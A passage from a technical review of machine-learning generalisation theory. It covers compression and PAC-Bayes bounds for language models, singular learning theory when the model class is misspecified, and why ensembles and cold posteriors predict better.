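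For a compressed version of a model with 124 million parameters, the generalisation bound was 12.12 bits per token, below the 15.62 for uniform guessing. The standard version had a vacuous bound of 70.76. But the compressed version, the only one with a meaningful guarantee, was too poor to deploy. It often wrote ungrammatical sentences, and its loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits per token, against 4.35 for the standard version.

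In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) count each token, rather than each document, as a sample. For each token, they subtract the loss expected given the preceding text from the actual loss. The difference averages zero whatever came before, so the running total is a martingale. Azuma's inequality limits such totals almost as tightly as Hoeffding's limits sums of independent terms. Counting tokens gives far more samples and allows less severe compression, so they could use existing models with the weights rounded to a few bits. The table gives bounds from both approaches, in bits per token.

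| Model | Sample unit | Bound | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 124 million parameters, compressed in training | Document | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 design, 849 million, compressed in training | Document | 12.01 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124 million, rounded weights | Token | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 774 million, rounded weights | Token | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion, 2-bit weights | Token | 4.28 | 14.97 |
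| LLaMA2, 13 billion, 2-bit weights | Token | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion, 2-bit weights | Token | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The token bounds cover only the loss on new next tokens drawn after contexts from the dataset, not the loss after new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many different tokens can follow a typical context, so a model cannot do well by repeating its training data. They also find that an estimate of the bounded quantity tracks performance on other tasks almost perfectly, though only across a handful of GPT-2 models. Most of what the bound certifies seems to come from short contexts. A GPT-2 model given only the last four tokens had a bound of 7.9 bits, nearly as good as the 7.6 bits for one given 1,024.

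The evidence that larger models have better generalisation bounds is mixed. In the document experiments, all four larger models had better bounds than the smallest, but the improvement was at most 0.17 bits and did not grow steadily with size. In the token experiments, the bounds got worse with size when every weight had the same number of bits. With 2-bit weights, 1.2 trillion tokens and a loss range of about 20 bits, the penalty for storing the weights is roughly 1.3 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.0 bits for the 70-billion one, and the larger model's lower training loss does not make up the difference.

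That comparison holds the data fixed. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) instead increases data and parameters together, following the Chinchilla results, so the number of parameters per token stays roughly constant. Two other parts of its bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss shrink as models grow: the variance of the loss across tokens, and the drop in accuracy from rounding the weights. The bound therefore falls with scale, although it does not explain why rounding harms larger models less.

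Other work gets a shorter description by encoding something smaller than the weights. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the internal features a model uses. With a calibration set of 200,000, the generalisation bound for the small GPT-2 was 14.84 bits, just below the 15.62 bits for guessing. For Gemma-2B, the bound was 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for guessing. With a calibration set of 32,000, the GPT-2 bound was vacuous.

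*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) studies prompts tuned on a few examples while the model stays fixed, and shows how much the prior matters. Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. If the prior gives every possible prompt equal probability, each prompt's negative log probability is 216 nats, and the generalisation bound is vacuous for 100 examples. If the prior comes from a language model that gives this prompt 3 bits per token, the negative log probability is 42 nats and the generalisation gap is at most 0.47.

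### Simple functions fill more of the weight space

The bounds apply to any compressible network that fits the data, but they don't explain why training finds one. One answer is that most weight settings that fit real data compute simple functions. A single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, shows how this can happen. The unit outputs "yes" when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ is positive, and all three weights are drawn from the same normal distribution. It can compute 14 different functions.

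| Kind of function | How many | Total probability | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores both inputs | 2 | 55% | 28% |
| Depends on one input | 4 | 19% | 4.8% |
| Depends on both inputs | 8 | 25% | 3.2% on average |

The prior on the weights gives simple functions more probability, even without a term for simplicity, because many different settings of the weights compute the same simple function. A theorem by Leonid Levin suggests the same for larger systems. If a short program maps settings to functions, a function that takes up a large share of the settings must have a short description. However, a function with a short description may still take up only a small share.

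Wilson and Izmailov found useful structure in random image networks too. With random weights of moderate size, an untrained network's outputs were more strongly correlated for two images of the same handwritten digit (0.88 to 0.90) than for images of different digits (0.75 to 0.85). They also cite Zhang and colleagues, who raised a simple classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 54% to 71% by first passing the images through an untrained convolutional network. The improvement came from the network's architecture.

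### Gradient descent as a Bayesian sampler

If simple functions dominate the posterior, a trained network should generalise well as long as training resembles sampling from it. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly estimates the slope of the loss from a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Early comparisons with Bayesian sampling focused on the noise introduced by using small batches. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant step size eventually keeps moving around an optimum, and that with suitable settings the distribution of the weights approximates a posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) derives an exact correspondence with Bayesian sampling if the noise is constant and equally strong in every direction, but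 neural networks do not generally meet these conditions.

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compares functions instead of weights. Two networks count as the same function if they give the same labels to a chosen set of inputs. With two labels and 100 test images, there are $2^{100}$ possible functions, about $10^{30}$. The paper trains networks many times from random starts until they make no training errors, and records how often each function appears. It then compares these frequencies with the Bayesian probability of each function, given zero training error.

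A function's Bayesian probability correlated well with how often training produced it. A tiny fraction of the functions held most of the Bayesian probability, and training mostly produced those same functions. The paper concludes that SGD behaves "to first order like a Bayesian optimiser" and is not the main source of the preference for simple functions. The choice of optimiser and its settings still caused smaller differences.

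This evidence comes from small classification problems such as handwritten digits. Random weights almost never fit a large training set, so researchers cannot measure the Bayesian probabilities by sampling weights until enough of them fit. The experiments instead estimated these probabilities with Gaussian processes, which describe very wide networks. The comparison also assumes zero training error, which large language models do not reach, so extending the claim to them is a guess.

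In 2025, Chris Mingard, Ard Louis and colleagues used an even smaller setting to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data. They studied the $2^{128}$ possible functions from seven yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no output, and weakened the network's bias towards simple functions by increasing the spread of the random starting weights. The prior over functions, together with how well functions of each complexity fit the data, accurately predicted what trained networks learned. Complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones, so a mild bias towards simplicity is not enough for good generalisation. As complexity increases, the prior probability of each function has to fall about as fast as the number of functions rises.

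### The optimiser and learned features

Many theorists attribute more of this generalisation to the optimiser. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) presents double descent as a consequence of the training algorithm's bias towards certain solutions. *Deep learning* (2021), a statistical review, likewise holds that training algorithms select particular solutions from all those that fit the data perfectly.

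The two accounts can agree, because gradient descent can favour the same solutions as a Bayesian prior. Suppose a linear model has to satisfy $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$. Gradient descent moves the weights only along $(1, 2)$, so if they start at zero it reaches $(1, 2)$, the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. If the starting weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution, gradient descent removes the error along $(1, 2)$ and leaves the rest of the draw unchanged. The result is an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior with that distribution as its prior.

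The agreement depends on the optimiser. If every step changes both weights by the same amount, starting from zero leads to $(1.67, 1.67)$, which fits the data equally well but makes different predictions on new inputs. For nonlinear networks, even ordinary gradient descent matches the posterior only approximately, and experiments are needed to measure how closely.

Wilson replies that the special biases of SGD are helpful but not necessary. In some of the experiments he cites, training on the full dataset at each step instead of random batches did nearly as well. These experiments show that the noise in SGD is not needed, but they still use gradient descent. In other experiments, drawing random weights until some fitted the data gave competitive results, but this method works only for very small training sets.

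Feature learning is a harder objection. A standard Gaussian process compares inputs by a fixed measure of similarity, whereas a network learns its own. In Wilson's example, a network trained to predict which way a face is turned learns to represent photographs of different people at the same angle similarly, even though their pixels may be very different. He considers this a large part of what sets networks apart. The Gaussian process that reproduced the random-label result classified only 54.3% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly, while good convolutional networks get well over 90%. A general preference for smooth functions evidently leaves much of the networks' success unexplained.

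Feature learning is compatible with the Bayesian picture, since the posterior of a finite-width network can also favour useful features. But Gaussian-process estimates of that posterior mostly omit this effect, so their agreement with trained networks on easy tasks is little evidence that they would agree on harder ones. Louis (2025) treats inductive bias and feature learning as separate problems in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*.

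### Why does the bias suit real data?

No preference among functions helps on every problem. If all ways of labelling a set of images as "yes" or "no" were equally likely, every learner would average 50% accuracy on the images it had not seen. A preference for simple functions works only if some simple function predicts the data well, though that function need not be the one that generated the data. For example, a short rule for predicting the weather can beat guessing even if it ignores most of what determines the weather, and the countable-hypothesis bound applies to that rule.

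When Lotfi and colleagues removed structure from the data by shuffling the tokens within each training sequence, all their generalisation bounds got worse, and the one on the most likely next token became vacuous. Wilson's explanation is that both networks and natural data are biased towards low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. This would explain why one architecture, the transformer, succeeds on many kinds of data.

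What is simple for a network may differ from what is simple for a program. Copying a binary number takes a very short program, but an ordinary network trained only on odd numbers will often fail on even ones, because every training example ended in 1. Researchers have also spent decades keeping the architectures that worked on images and text and dropping the rest, so part of the match between networks and the world comes from human selection.

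That does not explain why photographs and sentences have regularities that any trainable network can find. *Deep learning* calls how well networks express natural functions an important issue, but sets it aside. One could test Wilson's explanation directly with a measure of the data's complexity that does not depend on a network. Such measures are practical for functions of seven yes-or-no inputs, but for photographs and text, the best available estimates of complexity come from trained networks.

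## What does singular learning theory say when the truth is outside the class?

Singular learning theory measures the complexity of a solution by how much of the weight space gives almost the same loss. Sumio Watanabe began developing it in the 1990s for models where the number of parameters, the usual measure of complexity, is misleading. Counting parameters works for regular models, which have one best parameter setting and a loss that curves upwards in every direction around it. In a singular model, many settings give the same best distribution, or the loss is flat in some direction.

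Wei and Lau (2023), in *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities*, illustrate this with a two-weight network that computes $a\tanh(bx)$. If the true function is zero, the network fits perfectly whenever $a=0$ or $b=0$, so the best settings form a cross. Near the centre of the cross, the excess loss is proportional to $a^2b^2$. No normal distribution has this shape, so the Bernstein–von Mises theorem does not apply. In their plots, the posterior was still far from normal after 5,000 observations, even when the true function was not zero.

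To measure complexity in such cases, let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of weight settings whose expected loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number $m$ is its multiplicity. The table gives both for four models with two weights.

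| Excess loss near the best weights | $\lambda$ | $m$ | Half the parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $w_1^2$, with $w_2$ unused | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| $w_1^2 w_2^2$ (the cross) | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| $w_1^4 + w_2^4$ | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

Reducing the tolerance $\varepsilon$ by a factor of 100 leaves 1/100 of the volume in the first model but 1/10 in the second, so good settings are easier to find in the second. As Wei and Lau note, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters in a regular model and at most half in a singular one.

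### The free-energy formula

The free energy $F_n$ is the total log loss of the posterior predictive on $n$ observations. Under conditions discussed below, Watanabe proved that

$$F_n = nL_n(w_0) + \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O(1)$$

Here $w_0$ is a setting of the weights that gives the best hypothesis in the class, and $L_n(w_0)$ is its average log loss on the data. The first term is therefore the total loss of the best hypothesis, and it includes all the extra loss due to misspecification. If the best hypothesis has a KL divergence of 0.01 nats from the truth, misspecification adds about 10,000 nats over a million observations.

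The second term measures how hard it is to find good weights. With $n$ observations, a learner can detect differences in loss of about $1/n$, so it must find the region with volume $V(1/n)$. The prior probability of this region is roughly $n^{-\lambda}$, so its negative logarithm is roughly $\lambda \log n$. The third term is a small reduction for places where flat directions cross. The remainder, which includes the effect of the prior, stays bounded as $n$ grows.

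For the cross with a million observations, the second and third terms add up to 4.3 nats, compared with 13.8 nats from the formula for a regular model with two parameters.

*Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the same expansion applies to a small region around any local minimum. The region with the lowest free energy gets the most posterior probability. Suppose one region has a learning coefficient of 10 and a second has 50, but the second's loss is 0.001 nats lower per observation. Ignoring the smaller terms, the first region's free energy is about 360 nats lower after 100,000 observations. The two are equal near 527,000 observations, and after a million the second region's free energy is about 450 nats lower. Neither region has to contain the truth. The formula describes a learner that accepts more complexity as it sees more data, until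 it reaches the best hypothesis in the class.

### What changes when the class is misspecified

*Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory* (Watanabe, 2010) treats realizability and regularity as separate matters, so there are four cases.

| | Regular | Singular |
|---|---|---|
| Realizable | Law holds, $\lambda = d/2$ | Law holds, $\lambda \le d/2$ |
| Unrealizable | Law holds, $\lambda = d/2$ | Law holds if the problem is renormalizable |

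The law in the table gives the expected loss on a new observation. For a posterior with tempering exponent $\eta$, the expected log loss of the posterior predictive is approximately

$$L_0 + \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\lambda - \nu}{\eta} + \nu\right)$$

Here $L_0$ is the expected loss of the best hypothesis, including its KL divergence from the truth. $\nu$, which Watanabe calls the singular fluctuation, reflects how much the log loss on each data point varies across the posterior. With the standard exponent of 1, $\nu$ cancels and the expected loss is $L_0 + \lambda/n$. A single hypothesis drawn from the posterior has an expected loss of $L_0 + (\lambda + \nu)/n$.

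In the earlier example, the learner assumes a standard deviation of 1 when the true value is 2. The model has one parameter, so $\lambda$ is 1/2 whether or not the assumption is right, but misspecification raises $\nu$ from 1/2 to 2. The posterior predictive is still $0.5/n$ nats worse than the best hypothesis, while the gap for a random draw from the posterior rises from $1/n$ to $2.5/n$ nats.

Nobody can compute $L_0$ without knowing the true source, but a learner can estimate the loss on new data. Watanabe shows that this loss is approximately the training loss plus $\eta$ times the variance, across the posterior, of the log loss on each training point. In the example, this correction is $4/n$. The Akaike information criterion, a standard method that counts parameters, would add only $1/n$.

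### The renormalizable condition

Let $p_0$ be the best-in-class distribution and $p_w$ the one given by weights $w$. A problem is renormalizable if there is some constant $A > 0$ such that, for every hypothesis close enough to $p_0$,

$$L(w) - L_0 \;\geq\; A\,\mathrm{KL}(p_0, p_w)$$

Under this condition, a hypothesis that differs from the best one must also predict worse, by at least a fixed proportion of the difference. Realizable problems meet the condition with $A = 1$, because the two sides are then the same quantity. Regular problems also meet it.

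Troiani and Murfet use a related condition, called relatively finite variance, in their version of the theorem. It concerns the difference in log loss between $w$ and the best hypothesis on one random observation. The average square of this difference must be at most a constant times its average, which limits the effect of chance. Over $n$ observations, the best hypothesis's expected lead over $w$ grows in proportion to $n$, while the random variation in that lead grows with $\sqrt{n}$. If the average square could stay large while the average lead went to zero, chance would determine which hypothesis fit better until $n$ was very large.

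The example with two equally bad coins fails this condition. Against a fair coin, the difference in expected loss between the 0.25 and 0.75 hypotheses is zero, but the average squared difference between their losses on each toss is $(\log 3)^2$, or about 1.2, which is larger than any constant times zero. More generally, the condition requires all the best settings of the weights to give the same distribution.

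In regression that assumes normal noise of fixed variance, the renormalizable condition holds if the network can compute the true average outcome, even when the real noise is not normal, because the noise affects all the hypotheses equally. If the network cannot compute the true function, the condition still holds when the set of functions it can compute is convex. The functions of a fixed-size network generally do not form a convex set, so they might curve around the true function, and a learner could then change its predictions a great deal while barely changing its loss.

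### A model with too little to choose between

Watanabe's counterexample has exactly this geometry. The data are points in the plane from a standard normal distribution centred at the origin. Each hypothesis is a normal distribution of the same shape centred at

$$\left(a,\; \sqrt{a^4 - a^2 + 1}\right)$$

for some number $a$. The squared distance from the origin to this point is $a^4 + 1$, so every hypothesis is false. The best one has $a = 0$ and its centre at $(0, 1)$.

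Near that point, the centres almost follow a circle around the origin. At $a = 0.1$, the KL divergence from the best hypothesis is 0.005 nats, but the excess loss, $a^4/2$, is 0.00005. The ratio of excess loss to KL divergence falls in proportion to $a^2$ as $a$ approaches 0, so no positive $A$ satisfies the condition.

Compared with the best hypothesis, the total extra log loss of hypothesis $a$ on $n$ observations is approximately

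$$\frac{n a^4}{2} - \sqrt{n}\,a\,\xi$$

where $\xi$ is a standard normal number that represents the luck of the sample. This is lowest at $a = (\xi / 2\sqrt{n})^{1/3}$, which shrinks as $n^{-1/6}$. A thousand times more data therefore brings the estimate only about three times closer to the best value, compared with 32 times in a regular model. The excess loss depends on $a^4$, so it shrinks as $n^{-2/3}$ instead of $1/n$. Going from 1,000 observations to a million reduces it by a factor of 100, where the law would predict 1,000.

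With the standard exponent, however, the averaged forecast has a lower expected loss than the best hypothesis, and the gap also shrinks as $n^{-2/3}$. This happens because the posterior spreads over an arc of centres, and the average of points on an arc lies inside it, closer to the origin. These gains add up to a lead that grows as $n^{1/3}$. In the free-energy formula, the learner instead falls behind by $\lambda \log n$, so even the sign is wrong. This is another case of what Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression.

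The counterexample shows that the law can fail in a smooth model with one parameter, but not how common such failures are. Watanabe's estimate, which uses the training data to predict the loss on new data, still works here. Wei and Lau add that the theory can continue without the renormalizable condition, but that the mathematics is then considerably harder.

### The link to Solomonoff's mixture

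Troiani and Murfet showed that the total log loss of Solomonoff's mixture exceeds a Bayesian learner's by at most a constant. The learner's total log loss is its free energy, so

$$-\log M(X^n) \;\leq\; F_n + O(1)$$

where $M(X^n)$ is the probability that Solomonoff's mixture gives to the data. If the data are independent draws from one source that satisfies the conditions of Watanabe's theorem, the free-energy formula gives the size of $F_n$. The learning coefficient, which comes from the geometry of the weights, thus appears in a bound on the length of a code based on computer programs. An earlier result by Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, has the same logarithmic terms but assumes a realizable source. In their code, a sender first describes a distribution and then uses it to encode the data. Distributions that occupy more of the weight space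 get shorter descriptions.

Troiani and Murfet's inequality is an upper bound, so it does not show that a low learning coefficient means a short program. Misspecification loosens the bound. If the true source is computable, Solomonoff's mixture gives a code length at most a constant longer than that source does, so the bound exceeds the actual code length by a gap that grows linearly in $n$. In that case the learning coefficient may describe the network class well, but it has little to do with the shortest description of the data.

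### Measurements in trained networks

Mathematicians have worked out exact learning coefficients for only a few architectures. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) treats deep networks without nonlinear units and shallow ones with ReLU units, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper limits for shallow networks with smooth units. For larger networks, researchers estimate a local version that describes the region around one trained solution. They take random samples of weights near the trained weights $w^*$, favouring those with low loss, and compute

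$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\log n}\left(\text{average loss of the samples} - L_n(w^*)\right)$$

When the samples follow the right distribution, each direction in which the loss grows like $w^2$ adds 1/2 to the result, however steep the curve is. A direction in which the loss grows like $w^4$ adds 1/4, and a completely flat direction adds nothing.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the estimate to networks that suddenly start to generalise long after fitting their training data. The estimate depends on how far the samples spread. Keeping them close to the trained weights reduces bias but makes the estimate noisier, because the sampler moves less. If they spread too far, they may cross into the region of a different solution.

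In the largest of these studies, Urdshals and colleagues estimated local learning coefficients for Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, at many points in training. They also measured how much they could compress each model, for example by rounding its weights, before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with larger estimated coefficients were generally harder to compress, and for rounding the relationship was linear over much of training. Because the true coefficient of a large transformer is unknown, this agreement with a separate measurement is useful evidence that the estimates capture a real property of the models. It does not test the free-energy formula, since other theories also predict that flatter solutions tolerate more rounding.

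*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying network internals, reports that the coefficient can also distinguish models that were trained differently but have similar training losses. The results are less clear for ReLU networks, whose units have a sharp corner at zero, because Watanabe's proofs require functions without corners. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) proves a link between the local coefficient and error on new data under the same requirement, but its experiments on small ReLU networks, which do not meet it, did not clearly support the theorem.

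Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, handle ReLU's corners with a direct proof. They assume that a smaller ReLU network generates the data and that the inputs are bounded. The coefficient of $\log n$ in the free energy is then at most half the number of parameters in the smaller network, however many extra layers the learner uses. With 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and one output, the true network has 61 parameters, so the bound is 30.5 even if the learner has millions. But the proof depends on realizability. If the smaller network only approximates the truth, the proof doesn't show that the bound still holds when layers are added.

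### Does the theory explain generalisation?

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) argues that the theory does not explain why neural networks do well where other flexible models fail. The functions a Bayesian learner favours depend on its prior over the weights and on which function each setting of the weights computes. Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any choice of either, so they cannot explain the difference. Skalse compares a network with 500,000 weights, trained on 50,000 images of digits, with a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points. One would expect the polynomial to generalise badly. Skalse adds that the theorems describe the limit of infinite data, where classical theory already explains why learners generalise. Skalse prefers the explanation that simple functions fill more of the weight space.

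Skalse's main example is a polynomial in which the coefficient of each higher power is a product of more weights:

$$\theta_1 + \theta_2\theta_3\,x + \theta_4\theta_5\theta_6\,x^2 + \theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}\,x^3 + \theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}\,x^4$$

Skalse claims that, given the single data point $(1, 1)$, $x^4$ has the lowest learning coefficient, although the constant 1 is the simplest solution. A direct calculation does not support this. With one data point, the coefficient is 1/2 at every solution. With enough data to determine all five terms, it is 5/2 for both $x^4$ and the constant, and the multiplicity slightly favours the constant.

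The general point is right, though, as a simpler model shows. If a learner computes $(1-u^3)\,x^4$ with one weight $u$, the learning coefficient is 1/6 for the function $x^4$ and 1/2 for the zero function. By this measure, $x^4$ is simpler than the zero function because of how the model is built.

Daniel Murfet accepts that this can happen. In the discussion below Skalse's post, he explains that the learning coefficient measures how hard it is to refine an almost correct setting of the weights within a particular model, and was never meant to measure the complexity of a function in itself. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how any model with so many parameters can generalise, given that the usual penalty grows with the parameter count. He agrees that it is far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data, although it does reduce that problem to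 explaining why $\lambda + \nu$ is low for such networks and data. Skalse accepts that this reduction is useful. He expects low coefficients to go with simple functions in real networks, but says that this needs a further argument.

Misspecification makes that argument harder to apply. In the network $a\tanh(bx)$, the cross appears only if the true function is exactly zero. If the true function is tiny instead, with $ab = 0.001$, the learning coefficient rises from 1/2 to 1. This change barely affects the learner at first, because the signal is worth one nat only after about two million observations with inputs of typical size 1. Before then, 1/2 describes the learner's behaviour better, even though it is formally wrong.

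*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, an essay that praises the measurements but doubts the theory behind them, argues that any small mismatch between the model and the data usually destroys an exact singularity. It adds that in a network with many weights, the formula might need an unrealistic amount of data to become accurate. Its example is a weight matrix written as a product of two smaller ones. The theory's prediction requires a clear gap between directions that matter and directions that have no effect, but in real networks the strength of the directions tapers off gradually.

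Some flat directions remain even when the model is misspecified. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights never changes the function. But a unit with 1,000 inputs and 10 outputs has 1,011 parameters and only one such direction, so these symmetries barely reduce the effective number of parameters. If a misspecified network uses all its remaining capacity to get slightly closer to the truth, its learning coefficient in the limit could be near half the parameter count. The low learning coefficients in the theorems arise mainly because the true source is simpler than the model.

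Nobody seems to have checked whether a real network satisfies either the renormalizable condition or relatively finite variance. Murfet lists relatively finite variance as an open question, along with whether the limit of unlimited data is relevant in practice and how training by gradient descent relates to the posterior. A direct check would be difficult because both conditions compare hypotheses with the best one in the class, and nobody knows which weights produce that hypothesis in a large network.

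## Why do altered posteriors often predict better in neural networks?

The posterior favours hypotheses that do well individually, but a Bayesian forecasts with their average. Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, argues that this difference makes the posterior a poor set of weights for forecasting when every hypothesis is false. For any distribution $q$ over hypotheses and a new observation $x$, Jensen's inequality gives

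$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[-\log \mathbb{E}_{h \sim q}\, h(x)\right]}_{\text{loss of the averaged forecast}} \;\leq\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{h \sim q}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[-\log h(x)\right]}_{\text{average loss of the hypotheses}}$$

The posterior minimises the right-hand side of a standard PAC-Bayes bound. That side is lowest when $q$ puts all its weight on the best hypothesis in the class, and the posterior approaches this distribution as data accumulate. In a realizable problem, the same distribution also minimises the left-hand side, because no forecast can beat the true source. If every hypothesis is false, an average of several may forecast better than the best single one, and more data then move the posterior away from that average.

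Suppose again that a learner models measurements as normal with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1, while the true standard deviation is 2. The best hypothesis has an expected loss of 2.92 nats per measurement, compared with 2.11 for a forecaster who knows the true source. If the learner kept its weights spread over the possible means with a variance of 3, centred on the true mean, its averaged forecast would have variance 1 + 3 = 4 and match the true source exactly, even though the individual hypotheses would have an average loss of 4.42 nats. But the posterior's variance is only $1/n$ after $n$ measurements, so after 100 measurements the learner's loss is about 2.92 nats. Masegosa illustrates the same fault in a linear regression that assumes too little noise. The posterior concentrates near one line, but spreading the weights over lines of different heights would give better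 predictions.

### A bound that includes disagreement

Masegosa replaces Jensen's inequality with a tighter version that subtracts a diversity term from the average loss:

$$\text{loss of the averaged forecast} \;\leq\; \text{average loss of the hypotheses} - \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{h \sim q}\big(h(x)\big)}{2\max_h h(x)^2}\right]$$

The diversity term is zero if all the hypotheses with weight make the same forecast, and it grows as they disagree more. For equal weights on the two equally bad coins, with chances of heads of 0.25 and 0.75, the average loss is 0.837 nats and the diversity term is 0.056. Subtracting the second from the first gives a bound of 0.781, compared with an actual loss of 0.693 for the averaged forecast. A sharper version of the term, which Masegosa also uses, lowers the bound to 0.742.

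To learn from data, Masegosa turns this inequality into a second-order PAC-Bayes bound. It adds the usual KL penalty to the average training loss and subtracts the diversity measured on the training data. Nobody can compute the whole bound, because one part depends on the true source, but that part is the same for every $q$, so a learner can still find the $q$ that minimises the bound.

Masegosa proves that the distribution over hypotheses that minimizes average expected loss minus diversity predicts at least as well as the best single hypothesis. This result applies to a learner who knows the true source of the data or has unlimited data. With limited data, the ordinary posterior may be spread over many hypotheses, so the proof does not show that Masegosa's method predicts better than it does.

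The argument gives an explanation of why deep ensembles work. If a learner trains several networks to minimise the first-order bound, one optimal solution makes them all identical, so averaging them gains nothing. Masegosa tested the diversity term on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The networks in each ensemble started with the same weights and trained on the same batches, so only the diversity term could make them differ. These ensembles had a lower test log loss than a single network. The results were less consistent for variational methods, which approximate the posterior with a simpler distribution. On CIFAR-10 classification, none of these methods beat the single network.

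Ordinary deep ensembles have no diversity term, and Masegosa conjectures that their different random starts supply the disagreement. Wilson instead treats the members as samples from an approximate posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) found some support for Wilson's view in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* The ensembles' forecasts were closer than standard variational forecasts to those from a much more accurate sample of the posterior, though still distinct from them. Both explanations can be right, because a network's posterior may still be far from concentrating on one function, in which case samples from it also disagree.

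### The cold posterior effect

Masegosa's argument suggests that posteriors are too narrow, but the best-known experiments with neural networks found that making them even narrower improves predictions. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled weights from

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}$$

The ordinary posterior has a temperature $T$ of 1, and a cold posterior has a lower temperature. At $T = 0.0001$, each training example counts 10,000 times.

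They used two networks, each with a standard normal prior on every weight. One was ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10. The other classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. For CIFAR-10, the sampler went through the training images 1,500 times, and they averaged the predictions from 27 sets of weights saved during that run. For comparison, they trained a single network with SGD, which reached 92.22% accuracy.

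At temperature $T = 1$, the averaged forecasts were worse than a single SGD network on both CIFAR-10 and the film reviews. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and log loss improved substantially at temperatures below 0.1. Even at 0.0001, the averaged forecast was better than both the forecast at $T = 1$ and the SGD network. The best temperatures for the film reviews were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues found that many earlier papers had used similar adjustments, in one case because of a programming mistake. They knew of no published work with good results at $T = 1$.

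A cold posterior differs from a tempered posterior, which raises only the likelihood to a power and is proportional to $p(D \mid w)^{\eta}\, p(w)$. Cooling leaves the most probable weights unchanged and narrows the distribution around them. Tempering with $\eta > 1$ also narrows the distribution, but it moves the peak away from the prior and towards the weights that fit the data best. Aitchison (2020) points out in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks* that, with a normal prior, the two are equivalent if one changes the prior's variance. For example, a cold posterior with $T = 0.01$ and a prior variance of 1 is the same as a tempered posterior with $\eta = 100$ and a prior variance of 0.01.

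The poor results at $T = 1$ could come from the sampling, the prior or the likelihood. To check the sampling, Wenzel and colleagues generated data from small networks whose weights they drew from the prior, so the model was correct by construction. $T = 1$ then gave the best predictions, both with their sampler and with a slower one that has no systematic error. They also varied the number of images per step from 32 to 256 on the CIFAR-10 task, and the cold posterior was best every time.

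Wenzel and colleagues thought the likelihood was probably not the reason altered posteriors predict better, because the same likelihood works well with SGD. They suspected the prior more. When they drew weights for ResNet-20 from it, a typical network gave high probability to the same few classes for every image. Changing the prior's variance did not remove this effect, and in simpler networks it became stronger as they added layers or units.

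### Labels cleaner than the model expects

A small example shows how the likelihood and prior together could cause the effect. Suppose a learner estimates, separately for each image, the chance that a person would label it "cat", with a uniform prior on that chance. It sees one person's label for each image, "cat", and predicts what a second person would say. The uniform prior implies that two people agree two-thirds of the time. The table compares a case where people always agree with one where each person gives the more common label 70% of the time.

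| Exponent $\eta$ | Forecast for a second "cat" | Log loss if people always agree | Log loss with 70% labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 1.09 |

If people always agree on the label, the prior implies more noise than there is, and a high exponent corrects for this. With the 70% labels, two people agree only 58% of the time, so the prior implies too little noise and an exponent below 1 is better.

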